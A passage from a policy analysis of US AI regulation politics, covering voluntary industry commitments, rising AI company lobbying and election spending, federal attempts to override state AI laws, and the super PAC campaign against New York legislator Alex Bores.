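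These results may be compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about rules that went much further than what companies were already doing, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would only require existing practices. A company's promise may therefore make it easier to pass a law that requires the same thing, but harder to pass one that requires more. This fits what happened in California, where SB 53, which mostly wrote existing company practices into law, passed a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. Newsom had other reasons for his decisions, so the case only illustrates the idea.

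The environmental results may not fully apply to AI. Outsiders can measure pollution more easily than they can check an AI company's security, so the public may not know whether a promise about AI is modest. That could make a weak promise more reassuring, or lead people to distrust all such promises. Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese developers also did not sign the accord, and Malhotra and colleagues would expect a partial agreement to have less effect.

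*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the link between people's trust in AI companies and their support for strong regulation disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. These are correlations, but they suggest that a promise would reduce demand for a law mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, an effect that a new incident could quickly undo.

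In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace planned binding rules for general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct for developers, initially without penalties. The EU's negotiators kept binding duties for these models when they agreed on the AI Act the next month. The attempt to displace binding rules failed in this case, when the law was close to completion and had strong supporters.

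Politicians who announce a voluntary agreement can limit the damage by explaining what it leaves out. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments on a cheap policy that would enrol households in green energy unless they opted out. The prospect of this policy reduced support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little automatic enrolment would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. People still supported automatic enrolment after this.

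A hearing might also make people distrust the legislators and so reduce support for regulation, even when the legislators hoped to build support. *Growing Number of Americans Oppose Government Regulation of Social Media* (Bluey, 2017) describes an Axios and SurveyMonkey poll taken after Congress questioned Facebook, Twitter and Google about Russian interference in the 2016 election. More Americans than before the hearings worried that the government would go too far in regulating the platforms. The poll cannot show that the hearings caused the change, and Bluey was writing for a conservative outlet that welcomed the result.

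### The growth of AI lobbying and election spending

Companies can respond to a bill by organising against it and its supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $300,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. In the first half of 2026, together they spent about $5.8 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

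| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | About the same as in recent years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | About the same as in recent years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

More than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's total came in the second quarter, when they spent a record $3.17 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia. Spending rose again in the third quarter, which included the Hugging Face break-in and the Senate's talks on a safety bill. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) connects the increase with criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company,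 according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The center campaigns for stricter limits on political money. It thinks the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to resist regulation.

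Not all of this money was spent opposing AI rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies also lobby about data centres, chip exports and government contracts, and would do so even if nobody had proposed a safety bill.

### The attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, existing or future, for ten years. The Senate version made some federal broadband funding depend on a state's compliance.

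Members of both parties opposed the provision, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, as did child-safety groups and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of performers' voices. She and Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

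The defeat did not end the effort, but supporters tried different methods.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | House Republican leaders try to add an override to the annual defence bill | They leave it out after objections from both parties |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to look at withholding broadband money | Puts pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws |
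| Early 2026 | The White House asks Congress to override many state AI laws | Congress does not pass the proposal |
| September 2026 | A bipartisan Senate draft would combine federal safety duties with limits on state enforcement | Talks stall |

Unlike the others, the Senate draft would have replaced state rules with federal duties at least as demanding as those in SB 53. The 2025 moratorium, for example, would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Three years of state bills may have helped bring about the Senate draft, since companies had more reason to accept a federal law once states had rules for it to replace.

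### The campaign against Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote, with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated goals of the industry's funds are to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

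That November the fund chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Some advertisements against him were about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works with the immigration authorities, and not about AI. Groups that favoured AI safeguards spent money to support him. *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* (2026), an article on the Greek news site hashmag.gr, puts the cost of the fight at $27 million and calls the result a draw.

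On 23 June 2026, Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026), who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. The race had several well-known candidates, including a grandson of President Kennedy, and money on both sides, so nobody can say whether the campaign against Bores decided the result. The defeat kept Bores out of Congress, but the RAISE Act will still take effect in January 2027.

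The campaign could do wider damage if it frightened other legislators, even without proof that the advertisements had worked. There is little sign of this so far. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after the fund announced its campaign, and Illinois's governor signed a law requiring audits the month after Bores lost. States passed somewhat fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but four states, including Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and the president's threats may explain part of the fall. Counting laws also cannot show how many legislators decided not to propose a bill.

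### Did failed bills provoke the industry?

Government activity seems to attract lobbyists. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009) compared policy areas and found that the number of lobbyists in an area depended more on how many hearings Congress held than on how much the government spent. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues) argues that a few groups may promote a new idea, but the lobbying community usually grows only once government starts to act on it. On this evidence, hearings on AI would have brought in more lobbyists even without a law. But lobbyists also ask for hearings, so lobbying probably causes some of them.

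Failed bills contributed in at least two ways. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024, which gave it practice and a reason to prepare for more such fights. A year later, it became a major donor to Leading the Future. The roughly 1,000 AI bills that states had introduced in 2025 also gave supporters of the moratorium a strong talking point for overriding the states. They cited the bills as proof that the country faced a confusing mass of rules, though most of the bills were going to fail.

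Other causes look more important. Trump's December 2025 order criticised a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which the governor had signed in 2024. Leading the Future singled out Bores after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, while the governor was deciding whether to sign it. In both cases opponents were reacting to a rule that had been enacted or was close to it. Failed bills also seem unlikely to be the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic spent more on lobbying. Google and Microsoft faced many of the same state bills but spent about as much as before, perhaps because they already had large lobbying teams. OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies that had quickly become important, and they would have needed lobbyists in any case.

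The industry would probably have organised without the failed bills, though perhaps more slowly. Organised opposition is mostly a response to any attempt to regulate a powerful industry, including one that succeeds, but a successful bill also gives the public some protection. A sponsor who introduces a bill mainly to make a point should consider whether the attention it brings is worth the opposition it may provoke.

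### The opponents' case

Opponents of state AI laws have reasons beyond self-interest. They argue that a model developed in one state is used in all of them, so California's legislature can in effect set policy for people who never voted for it. Companies may also face different definitions and duties in each state. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A large company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere, but a small one may struggle to keep track of many differences like this.

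Bills can impose some of these costs before they pass, because companies have to track them and guess which will succeed. The 2019 experiment on managers suggests that they may plan to use less AI when they expect a law. An ordinary state bill would probably have a smaller effect, because it is much less likely to pass.

This argument is stronger against laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, than against laws on frontier developers. New York copied much of SB 53's language, and the main state safety laws apply to a few large companies that can afford lawyers. Conflicting rules are also a better argument for a federal standard than for no rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passed federal rules.

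Opponents also warn that regulation could help China overtake the United States. The risk depends on what a rule requires. A law that makes companies publish safety frameworks is unlikely to make the country lose its lead, because the leading companies were publishing them anyway. Licensing is more worrying because it could delay new models. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the result might be less safe as well as less profitable. Legislators who propose such delays need to explain how other countries would respond.

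### What an open fight reveals

Conflict over AI law also helps by making people take positions that others can later hold them to and by bringing together groups that had not worked together. The moratorium fight did both. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, admitted she had not known the moratorium was in it and said she would have voted against the bill if she had. The governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups who objected in the summer of 2025 were ready to object again when the override returned in the defence bill a few months later.

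The 99 to 1 vote shows that the provision had become too unpopular to defend, but not that 99 senators believed states should regulate AI. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear he had lost, and others who liked the idea probably did the same. The failed deal between Blackburn and Cruz is more informative because it shows which exceptions a doubtful Republican wanted, including protection for children and performers. The White House later exempted child-safety laws when it asked Congress to override state rules.

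The industry also split openly. Anthropic and several of OpenAI's leaders had talked about the need for safeguards, but in 2026 they funded opposing political groups. Their donations cost more than testimony and so give legislators a better idea of which companies would help pass a bill. These benefits depend on the fight being public. Voters learn almost nothing about the AI policy donors want from an advertisement about a candidate's old job, and when a group hides its donors, voters can't even tell whose position it is promoting.
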